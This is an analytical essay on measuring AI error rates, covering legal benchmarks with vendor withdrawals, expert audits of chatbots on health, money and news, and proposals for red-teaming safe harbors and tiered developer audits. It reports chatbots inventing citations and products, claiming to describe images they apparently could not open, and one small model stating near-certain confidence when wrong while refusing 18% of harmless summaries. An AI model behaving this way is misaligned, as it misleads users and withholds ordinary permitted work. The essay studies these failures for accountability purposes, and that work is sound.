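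Withdrawals can raise the average score even if the tools are equally good. If every tool's true score is 75 and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, removing every score below 75 raises the expected average to about 77.4. Sellers who expect a poor result may also never sign up, which a rule about withdrawals can't fix.

The effect on the October report is unknown because the missing scores are private. The report is still useful to someone choosing among the four products in it, but it is weak evidence about legal AI in general. Vals could reduce the problem by setting the withdrawal deadline before sellers see any results and by always naming those who leave. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

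Companies that do well in such tests have a reason to publicize them. Alexi (2025) advertised its October result and pointed out that many well-known competitors had not taken part. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and Evaluating AI Solutions in Legal Work* promotes the February report, in which its CoCounsel tool did well, as a way to move "beyond vendor-speak to hard facts".

### Legal accuracy in 2026

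Thomson Reuters has its own legal benchmark, CoCoBench, with hundreds of tasks written by lawyers. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 of these tasks and judged it better than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The tasks took CoCounsel under eight minutes each and would have taken a lawyer six hours on average.

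This is an impressive result, although with only 50 tasks the plausible range is about 26% to 54%. It also doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. CoCoBench records both invented authorities and real cases that don't support the claim, but Alexander doesn't say how many of each the attorneys found. Alexander warns that citing a real case that doesn't support the claim can be more dangerous, because everything about the citation looks right. Magesh and colleagues gave the same reason for counting such citations as hallucinations.

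Outside tests in 2026 have mostly covered general-purpose models. On Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 expert-written questions about American immigration law, Claude Fable 5.1 led in October with 75.4%. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, which covers legal reasoning, the top three models all scored between 88% and 89%. This small spread suggests that the test no longer separates the best models well. Most of its tasks also supply the material to analyze, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can find the right case.

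EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes another Vals test, which evaluated 23 models on ordinary people's legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, though a missing referral isn't a factual error.

Neither these scores nor OpenAI's result on its high-stakes set, which combines law with medicine and finance, is a current equivalent of Stanford's 17% and 33%. Today's research tools can draw on much stronger models than GPT-4, so their rates are probably lower than those measured in 2024, but how much lower is unclear without a new outside test of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

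### Counting invented cases in court filings

Court records also provide evidence of legal errors. According to Vals, over 370 instances of court submissions with AI-invented citations or incorrect legal analysis had been reported worldwide by October 2025. In a press release that month, Alexi cited a 250% increase since May in cases of AI hallucinations in legal decisions.

These counts prove that false citations still reach courts despite years of warnings, and they set a minimum for the number of cases. They can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. A 250% increase means 3.5 times as many cases, but if AI-assisted filings grew fivefold over the same period, the rate per filing fell by 30%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to the problem, so they probably catch more false citations.

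A count also depends on how carefully lawyers check their work. The same tool could lead to many court cases if lawyers paste in its answers, and none if they read every source. Real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed are harder to catch than invented cases, which a database search will expose, so the counts probably miss many of the errors that Stanford found in tools linked to real cases.

It is often unclear which tool made an error. In 2025, a federal court in California sanctioned lawyers for a brief with numerous hallucinated citations. Assie (2025), in *AI in Legal*, wrote that Thomson Reuters had investigated and found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw had invented the cases. A public language model had contributed to the early research. Thomson Reuters' conclusion may well be right, but the company was investigating its own products. Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel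 To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026) reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell did not publicly name the tool responsible for its own hallucination problem in 2026.

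## Expert audits of chatbots on health, money and news

Outsiders test general chatbots much as Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools. They ask several chatbots a set of questions, save the answers and have specialists, such as doctors, financial advisers or journalists, grade them. The testers don't need a developer's permission, so no company can withdraw a poor result, whereas sellers could withdraw theirs from Vals AI's reports.

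Testers can use a chatbot through its website or app, as most people do, or through its application programming interface (API), which gives software developers paid access to a model. On the website or app, the company decides which model answers, whether it searches the web and what hidden instructions it receives, and can change any of these overnight. The API lets testers choose a specific version of the model and repeat the test, but the answers may differ from those in the app.

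### Health: false, incomplete or unsafe

Two experts judged half of five public chatbots' health answers to be "problematic" in a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025, with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

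According to the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. They also scored completeness and looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer can fail on these grounds without containing a false sentence, so the 50% is not a factual error rate.

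The researchers wrote the prompts to "strain" the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how often problems occur. Open-ended prompts, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers.

The summary's figure of 29 highly problematic answers from Grok looks wrong. It would leave only about 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that quality did not differ significantly among the five. The 29 probably includes Grok's somewhat problematic answers.

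*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, gives examples of the different failures that such a category can combine. In one study, chatbots gave unsafe advice by recommending water for infants, omitted emergency precautions from answers about miscarriage, and judged urgency poorly by suggesting that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history.

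*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of four older chatbots, in which 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. The rosacea study itself uses "hallucination rate" in another sense, to mean the share of a chatbot's references that are fabricated. This share ranged from 18.2% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot's medical statements were true.

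Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models and reported different types of failure separately. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* evaluates 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers (18%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none.

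Eleven questions are too few to rank the chatbots. A model that gets 24% of such questions wrong has about a 5% chance of answering all 11 correctly. If ChatGPT and Gemini were equally accurate, one of them would make all four errors about one time in eight.

The other study, *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, compared 20 answers from each of five chatbots with medical guidelines. None of the 100 answers contradicted the guidelines or gave harmful advice, so counting only contradictions would give every chatbot an error rate of zero. But average scores for agreement with the guidelines, on a scale from 0 to 3, ranged from 2.63 for ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) to 1.49 for Gemini, which left out more key information.

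These studies are too small and narrow to show how often current models give false medical information. But they suggest that an audit of newer models could find many incomplete answers and few dangerous ones. Grouping both under "problematic" would hide that difference.

### Money: marks for good advice

The British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025 and published the results in November. Researchers asked each tool 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, using a British location and a clean browser each time. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the test produced 228 answers.

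Which?'s experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The last criterion includes warning people to seek professional advice, so a tool could lose marks for a missing warning even if every statement was true. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%.

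Some of the failures were factual errors, such as Copilot's false claim to a traveler that a canceled or delayed flight always brings a full refund. Others were matters of judgment. Gemini's advice was to withhold money from a builder who does a bad job. Which? advises against this because it could put the customer in breach of contract. A court might well side with Which?, but the dispute is about what to do, and a fact-checker couldn't settle it by looking something up.

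A later Which? test in 2026 covered only personal finance. Which? put 15 questions, chosen from search trends, to the free versions of five tools and reported accuracy separately. Gemini scored highest, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. Graders could give partial credit, as in Vals AI's legal tests, so a score of 58% doesn't imply an error rate of 42%.

When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT recommended a product that doesn't exist. It also directed people who were looking for a lost pension to a government service that had closed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

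Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. This is a fair objection to the ranking, but it doesn't excuse individual errors, such as a savings account that doesn't exist. If a tool's accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 15 questions leave a 95% margin of error of about 10 points around its average, more than the gap between first and last place. Perplexity had the best accuracy score in the first test and tied for the worst in the second, which could reflect different questions, a changed product or chance.

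OpenAI replied that its own testing "with search enabled" gave different results, but it didn't give an accuracy figure or say which answers had changed. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread in its answer about council tax, so it must have searched for at least some of Which?'s questions. Whether it searched for all of them matters because savings and tax rates change often. But if the free product doesn't always search when it should, its users have the same problem.

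Which? also sells financial guidance by subscription, so it has a modest interest in free chatbots doing badly.

### News: three audits and three rankings

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The project team took the questions from audience searches and did not select for difficulty. They ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

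The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using each product's default settings. The EBU reports that 271 journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They counted an issue as "significant" if it materially affected the aspect being rated.

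The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but a significant accuracy problem in only 20%. More than half of the flagged answers therefore had no significant accuracy problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, and included answers with no direct source. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because 72% had bad sourcing.

On accuracy alone, the audit agrees closely with OpenAI's own figures. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 135 of 678 answers (20%) from ChatGPT, whose default model at the time was GPT-4o. OpenAI tested the same model on prompts representing ChatGPT conversations and found a major error in 20.6% of answers. The rates are nearly the same even though the journalists had every reason to be strict and OpenAI sells the product. Part of the match may be luck, since the questions, graders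 and definitions all differed.

Broadcasters do have such reasons. In the same report, the EBU and BBC call for more control over how AI companies use their journalism and warn about lost traffic. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favoritism among companies, but the journalists still knew they were grading AI. The project teams reviewed all the significant issues that journalists had flagged, which should have removed false alarms, but the report describes no equivalent review of the answers that passed.

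In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned fresh BBC stories in six languages into 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. They gave the questions to six models through the API, with web search on. A program scored the answers, so no specialist had to judge them.

The best models got over 90% right, but the five answer options helped. When the researchers ran the questions both ways on one day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. Across all the models, accuracy was 79% in Hindi and at least 89% in each of the other five languages, a gap that an English-only audit would miss.

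Not all the answers marked wrong were false. In about 9% of cases, the model had found the right information but replied in a form the program couldn't score. In another third, it had relied on a source whose details differed. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping sources put the share at 10% to 12%. A model that chose 10% was marked wrong because its answer didn't match the BBC article, though the figure may be correct.

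Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the largest of the three audits by number of questions. Forum AI, a company whose founders include journalists, put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers. Automated graders marked the answers, although Forum AI calls them "expert-judged". The experts only defined what a good answer looks like, and before the marking Forum AI adjusted the graders until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time.

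The launch post opens by stating that an answer about the US midterm elections has a 90% chance of being flawed, counting factual errors, partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled media. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. So more than half of all election answers were flawed only because of their slant or sources.

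The three audits rank the chatbots very differently.

| Chatbot | EBU and BBC: answers with a significant issue | Suzgun and colleagues: wrong multiple-choice answers | Forum AI: answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 15% (GPT-5) | 9% |
| Gemini | 76% | 4% (3 Flash), 6% (3 Pro) | 25% |
| Claude | Not tested | 10% (Sonnet 4.5) | 41% |
| Grok | Not tested | 5% (Grok 4) | 43% |
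| Copilot | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perplexity | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |

Grok ranks near the top on the multiple-choice test but at the bottom in Forum AI's audit. A multiple-choice question requires one fact, while Forum AI marked an answer as faulty if anything in it was false, which put long answers at a disadvantage. It marked 41% of Claude's answers as faulty. If Claude's answers averaged 20 claims and errors were independent, that rate would mean about 2.6% of its claims were false. Forum AI's post doesn't give the length of the answers, so readers can't tell how much length contributed to Claude's and Grok's poor results.

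The design of the Stanford test also gave some models an advantage. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models from companies that respect the BBC's ban on automated copying had more trouble finding the facts. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the questions, scored highest, though it beat Grok by less than a point.

The Stanford test also used GPT-5, while Forum AI mentions GPT-5.5 in its post, so some of the difference between the two results may be a real improvement in ChatGPT. But Forum AI's graders disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's 9% error rate, so the 9% is uncertain.

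### Questions built on a falsehood

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false stories. In July 2026 it and the American broadcaster NPR ran a test using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. For each story they wrote a neutral question ("Did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the story was true ("Why did this happen?"). One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

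NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into six chatbots with internet access, and NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR checked only the central claim. It also required a direct challenge at the start of the answer, so Meta AI failed on one story even though it warned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

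An audit's result depends heavily on its mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of neutral questions and 40% of leading ones. Its failure rate is 25% if the tester uses equal numbers of each, and 30% if the tester uses two leading questions for every neutral one. NewsGuard titled its August 2025 chatbot monitor *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, and a reader could easily mistake that rate for the share of all chatbot answers that are false.

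Google told NPR that such queries are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, which is probably true. If one question in 1,000 concerned a propaganda story and chatbots failed on a quarter of those, they would fail on one question in 4,000. If 800 million people each asked one question a week, that would still be 200,000 failures a week. The test doesn't measure how often people ask such questions, which only the companies know, but it does show how chatbots respond to them.

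NPR also searched for the same stories on ordinary search engines, a comparison that developers' figures leave out. It counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than search results did, and the AI summaries above the search results did so most often.

Ordinary accuracy scores can also miss how poorly models handle questions with false premises. Suzgun and colleagues made one detail false in each of a set of American and Canadian news questions. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on questions without false details, but their accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time.

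People make such mistakes in ordinary life, for example by misremembering a tax allowance. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance" when the limit on this tax-free British savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that risked breaking tax rules. Which? planted only one mistaken or garbled question in each of its four subject areas, so if all 40 questions counted equally, these four could have lowered a tool's score by at most 10 points out of 100. The *BMJ Open* study, by contrast, built pressure toward misinformation into its whole design.

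### Full Fact's trial and the developers' replies

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims it was investigating. Shortly before publishing each fact check, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to several models. After publication, the reporter asked again to see whether the models' answers reflected the correction.

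Full Fact used the API to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 "without specifying any particular model". It explained that it could not tell which versions people were using in apps or online.

In the first five months, Full Fact's staff recorded 39 major errors. Three of the models described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT both wrongly identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as being in Tel Aviv. Corrections sometimes introduced new errors. After Full Fact published a fact check about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok withdrew a remark it had wrongly attributed to him but then stated that he wasn't the mayor.

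Many of the 39 incidents involve several models. The 33 from before publication include 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 9 from ChatGPT and 28 from the three Gemini models combined. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. It also tested claims that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, which are harder than most of what people ask.

OpenAI replied that testing through the API did not reflect how consumers typically experience ChatGPT. This objection is serious in principle, because the setup can affect accuracy more than the choice of model does. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the ordinary ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol differs slightly from the API version.

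However, testing the app would not have reliably shown which model answered. The EBU tested the free apps and could identify the default models in ChatGPT and Gemini, but not the models in Copilot and Perplexity, which offered no choice of model. Full Fact could have run a sample of its questions in both the app and the API to see whether the difference mattered. It could also have recorded exact version names for ChatGPT and Grok, since being able to do so is the main advantage of the API. OpenAI knows exactly what free users get, but the reply that Full Fact published doesn't include a corrected result.

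OpenAI's second objection was that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This may explain more of the errors, since 27 of the 33 incidents before publication involved a picture or video. If a model can't open a link, any description it gives of the picture is a guess. But people do paste links into chatbots, and a chatbot that can't see an image should tell the user. ChatGPT instead described an AI-generated picture of a political rally as a car boot sale. If ChatGPT had not seen the picture, its error was claiming to know what the picture showed, rather than failing to recognize a fake.

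Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel. The objection is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers. The other seven came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation. That model made fewer errors than either older one, but two of its errors persisted after Full Fact had published its corrections.

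Google added that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, while the original test took place before the fact checks appeared. In Full Fact's own second round, models corrected themselves in several cases by citing its articles. Google's retest therefore doesn't show that the website would have debunked the claims on the day the picture went viral.

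Google could have strengthened its case by naming the model and publishing the dates, prompts and answers. Other retests are also hard to interpret. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Anyone who then reran those searches would have found no errors, but would have learned little about how Bing would handle the next false story.

These objections limit what the trial can show. Full Fact showed that several widely available models identified fake pictures as genuine when no correction was yet online, but not how often that happens to someone using the ChatGPT or Gemini app.

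### Results that arrive late

Outside audits often describe products that have since changed.

| Audit | Tested | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* | February 2025 | April 2026 | 14 months |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | October 2025 | Over 4 months |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months |
| Which?, first test | September 2025 | November 2025 | 2 months |
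| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | August 2026 | 6 weeks |

Between the EBU's test and its report, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. In OpenAI's own tests, the faster version of GPT-5 made major errors in 11.6% of answers, a little over half of GPT-4o's rate. If that improvement carried over to news, ChatGPT's rate would have fallen from the EBU's 20% to about 11% by the time the report came out. This estimate relies on OpenAI's own figures, which an outside audit is supposed to check.

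Old results also continue to be cited. In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's report on an EBU event in Geneva, repeated the 45% figure more than a year after the assistants had written the answers. The *BMJ Open* result was also more than a year old when it was published. Neither result is a good guide to current chatbots, but both remain sound evidence about the chatbots that companies offered the public when the answers were collected.

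Repeating an audit is more useful, provided the test stays the same. Between the BBC's two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. But the team had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, on which assistants do worst. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers to a question about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from easier questions.

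Full Fact has since tried to shorten the delay with a standing benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

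Daily repetition can show when a chatbot answers a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, which a single test would miss. It reveals much less about the chatbot's accuracy on other subjects. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, those 1,540 provide about as much information as 27 independent answers. Full Fact has published the questions and its model answers, so a company that disagrees with a grade can point to the answer it disputes. The company can also make sure its chatbot gets those 22 questions right, so Full Fact will need new ones for the further reports it plans over the next year.

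## Access, disclosure and legal enforcement

Full Fact's critics can check the questions and model answers it published, but developers usually don't publish the prompts, answers and grades they used to calculate their own error rates. Outsiders can run a different test, but a different result doesn't show whether the developer's figure was right.

### What developers and outsiders publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how much detail developers and outsiders give about their evaluations. They read 186 developers' model-release reports and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

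Sixteen volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with an unclear method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and gave the same score 85% of the time.

Developers' average score was 0.77, and third parties' was 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. A release report that didn't mention privacy, for example, scored 0 for privacy. The researchers found outside studies by searching for the seven subjects, so a study that didn't cover privacy was left out of the privacy score instead of getting a 0.

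The published tables allow a rough correction. The 0.77 average includes some later papers by developers; release reports alone averaged about 0.56. About two-thirds of the release reports' scores were zeros. Excluding the zeros raises the average to about 1.7, which closes roughly half the gap with third parties. The other half reflects less thorough reporting even where developers did report something.

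The seven subjects don't include factual accuracy, and Reuel and colleagues scored how fully tests were described, not whether they were sound, so a full description of a bad test could earn a 3. Their study therefore can't show whether developers' error rates are less reliable than outsiders'. Their scale can still be used to describe how such figures are reported. "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims", given without the number of prompts or a margin of error, would probably earn a 2.

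They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Accuracy helps sell a chatbot, so developers have more reason to publish error rates than carbon emissions, but also more reason to make the error rates look good.

The researchers found no third-party evaluations of data labelers' working conditions, because only the companies have the records. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty in measuring error rates on real users' conversations.

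### What an auditor would need

To verify a published error rate, an auditor would need at least five things.

| Material | What an auditor could check | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, and how the developer chose them | Whether they resemble real use or favor one model | Questions from public benchmarks, but not from private sets |
| Raw answers from every model compared | Whether the grades are right, and whether answers became shorter | A few examples at most |
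| The grader's version and instructions | How it divides answers into claims and treats unsettled ones | A general description |
| Exact model versions and settings, including search | Whether the developer tested the product people use | A product name and sometimes an effort setting |
| A human-graded sample | How many errors the grader misses and how many true claims it flags | An overall agreement rate, if anything |

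The model's raw answers are probably the most valuable item a developer can give an auditor. An auditor who has only the prompts must rerun the test, which becomes impossible once the developer retires the model. Saved answers can still be regraded, including by a different grader. The auditor should also choose which answers to check, since a developer could otherwise hand over those with the fewest errors.

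Even a large human audit could not precisely confirm a developer's reported improvement, though it could expose a badly wrong figure. Suppose a developer reports that false claims fell from 5% to 2.4% between two models, a 52% reduction, and experts who check 1,000 claims from each model find exactly those rates. If errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction still runs from about 22% to 70%. At ten minutes a claim, the check would take more than 300 hours.

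Outsiders can sometimes determine the model version without the developer's help. Brundage and colleagues describe an early tool, stampr-AI, that queries a model through its API to look for changes in the model's "fingerprint". Such a tool can show that something has changed, but not whether the model became more or less accurate.

### When outsiders can't use the benchmarked model

Sometimes outsiders can't test the model behind a published result. In August 2026, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited a small Apple language model that runs on the user's device. App developers can build on the general version. Apple also has versions specialized for tasks such as summarization, and it reported benchmark results for a version that outside developers can't use.

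Pandey and colleagues tested only the general version of Apple's model and said they were not disputing Apple's private results. They gave the model 110 questions with false premises, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69% of them confidently. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, did so between 7% and 26% of the time. The Apple model declined to answer fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions.

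The Apple model refused to summarize 18% of 310 harmless texts, while the other three models refused none. However, an automated judge found the Apple model's summaries the most faithful of the four. A single reliability score would not have shown both results.

Users had almost no way to spot the errors. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, whether or not it was right. The researchers trained a program to separate confident correct answers from confident wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. It would rank a correct answer above a wrong one about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Customers who can't recognize errors depend more on published error rates, so it matters which version a rate describes.

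The researchers also reduced the errors without access to the model's internals, by asking each question five times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions, confident false answers fell from 75% to under 3%. On ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the system answered only 28% of the questions.

The audit's own disclosure is incomplete because its logs don't record the model's build or the operating system version. Someone who reran the test and got a different result couldn't tell whether Apple had updated the model. No person checked the automated judge's verdicts on the summaries, although a second automated judge agreed with 88% of them. The other three models ran on remote servers, which may also have affected the comparison.

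### Legal protection for testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outside researchers need protection from the companies whose systems they test. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Companies can also sue researchers who break their terms of service, and researchers face further legal risk under US laws against unauthorized computer access and bypassing copyright protection.

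"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows published rules, such as respecting other people's privacy. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend such testers' accounts. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

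Criminals could call themselves researchers, so Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what a person did rather than on a claimed job title. Under their proposal, existing crimes would remain crimes, and companies could still act against misuse. But the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, or it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. OpenAI widened its own safe harbor to cover academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal.

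These protections would help audits of factual errors only slightly. Asking a chatbot about tax rates doesn't normally break any rules, and most outside audits of chatbots have gone ahead without special permission. Protection matters more for tests that try to make a model produce misinformation, which some companies' policies prohibited in 2024. It could also reassure a small research group that can't afford a lawsuit.

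A safe harbor does not give testers access to the developer's prompts or saved answers. In security research, testers usually keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days while the company fixes it. This rule suits error rates poorly, because reporting that a model misstated a tax rate gives criminals nothing to exploit, and a delay would make the results of an already slow audit more out of date.

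### Different levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose deeper access, with four levels of assurance that show how much an audit can rule out. They designed the levels for safety and security, so the last column below applies them to error rates. The costs are their own estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical audit | Estimated cost | What it could establish about an error rate |
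|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, mainly through an API | $300,000–$600,000 | How the model performs on the auditor's questions |
| 2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Whether the developer ran its tests as described and reported them fairly |
| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and relevant records | Several million dollars a year | Whether the developer is hiding unfavorable results |
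| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Whether the developer is deceiving auditors, even with great effort |

Level 2 is the most relevant to a claim such as OpenAI's 52.5%. Level 2 auditors rerun a sample of internal evaluations, which the paper says lets them detect cherry-picking of favorable results. In January 2026, its authors expected this level to become practical in the first half of that year and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

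Rerunning a company's test repeats any mistakes in its design, so the auditor would also need to grade some answers by hand and try prompts the company didn't choose.

The cost is a reasonable objection, since a startup might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit, and a large company might treat the audit as a formality. An audit of error rates alone should cost much less than these estimates because it doesn't require inspecting data centers or trying to steal a model. In the earlier example, 300 hours of expert grading at $200 an hour would cost $60,000, plus the cost of setting up secure access.

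Model updates can also make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each result to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they change. For a chatbot, a new model version or a change in when it searches the web should cause the result to expire.

They also acknowledge that their focus on serious harm leaves some errors out. When they compared their scheme with 300 recent AI incidents, they excluded invented citations in a machine learning book because the harm wasn't significant enough. Ordinary factual errors could therefore go unchecked even at a company that passes a demanding safety audit. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit if more companies needed audits. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to examine the proposal's costs carefully, but it doesn't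 mean they are wrong about the access problem.

### Private questions and private conversations

An auditor needs to keep its test questions secret, but they can leak into training if it sends them through an ordinary API. The developer also has to protect its users' private conversations.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can let one party's software run on another party's data without either side seeing everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. The method would keep the auditor's questions secret, but it can't be used to check their quality.

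Simpler arrangements could work now. An auditor could visit the developer's offices, grade a random sample of answers on a monitored computer, and leave with only the totals. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams" this way to examine each other's confidential records. Because test questions could leak into training data, the auditor could write new ones for each audit and publish them afterward.

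User privacy needs more care, because a confidentiality agreement between two organizations doesn't mean that users agreed to share their data. Longpre and colleagues recommend following the example of the University of Michigan, which acted as an intermediary when researchers studied Meta's social media data. The developer could also ask users for permission to share their conversations with auditors. This would protect privacy better, but the sample would be less representative if users who agree ask different questions from those who refuse.

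### Auditors who depend on developers

Brundage and colleagues write that developers take part in audits voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms, so an auditor who hopes to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Confidential contracts also often limit what an auditor can disclose. Sellers of legal research tools openly used similar power when they withdrew from Vals AI's tests before publication.

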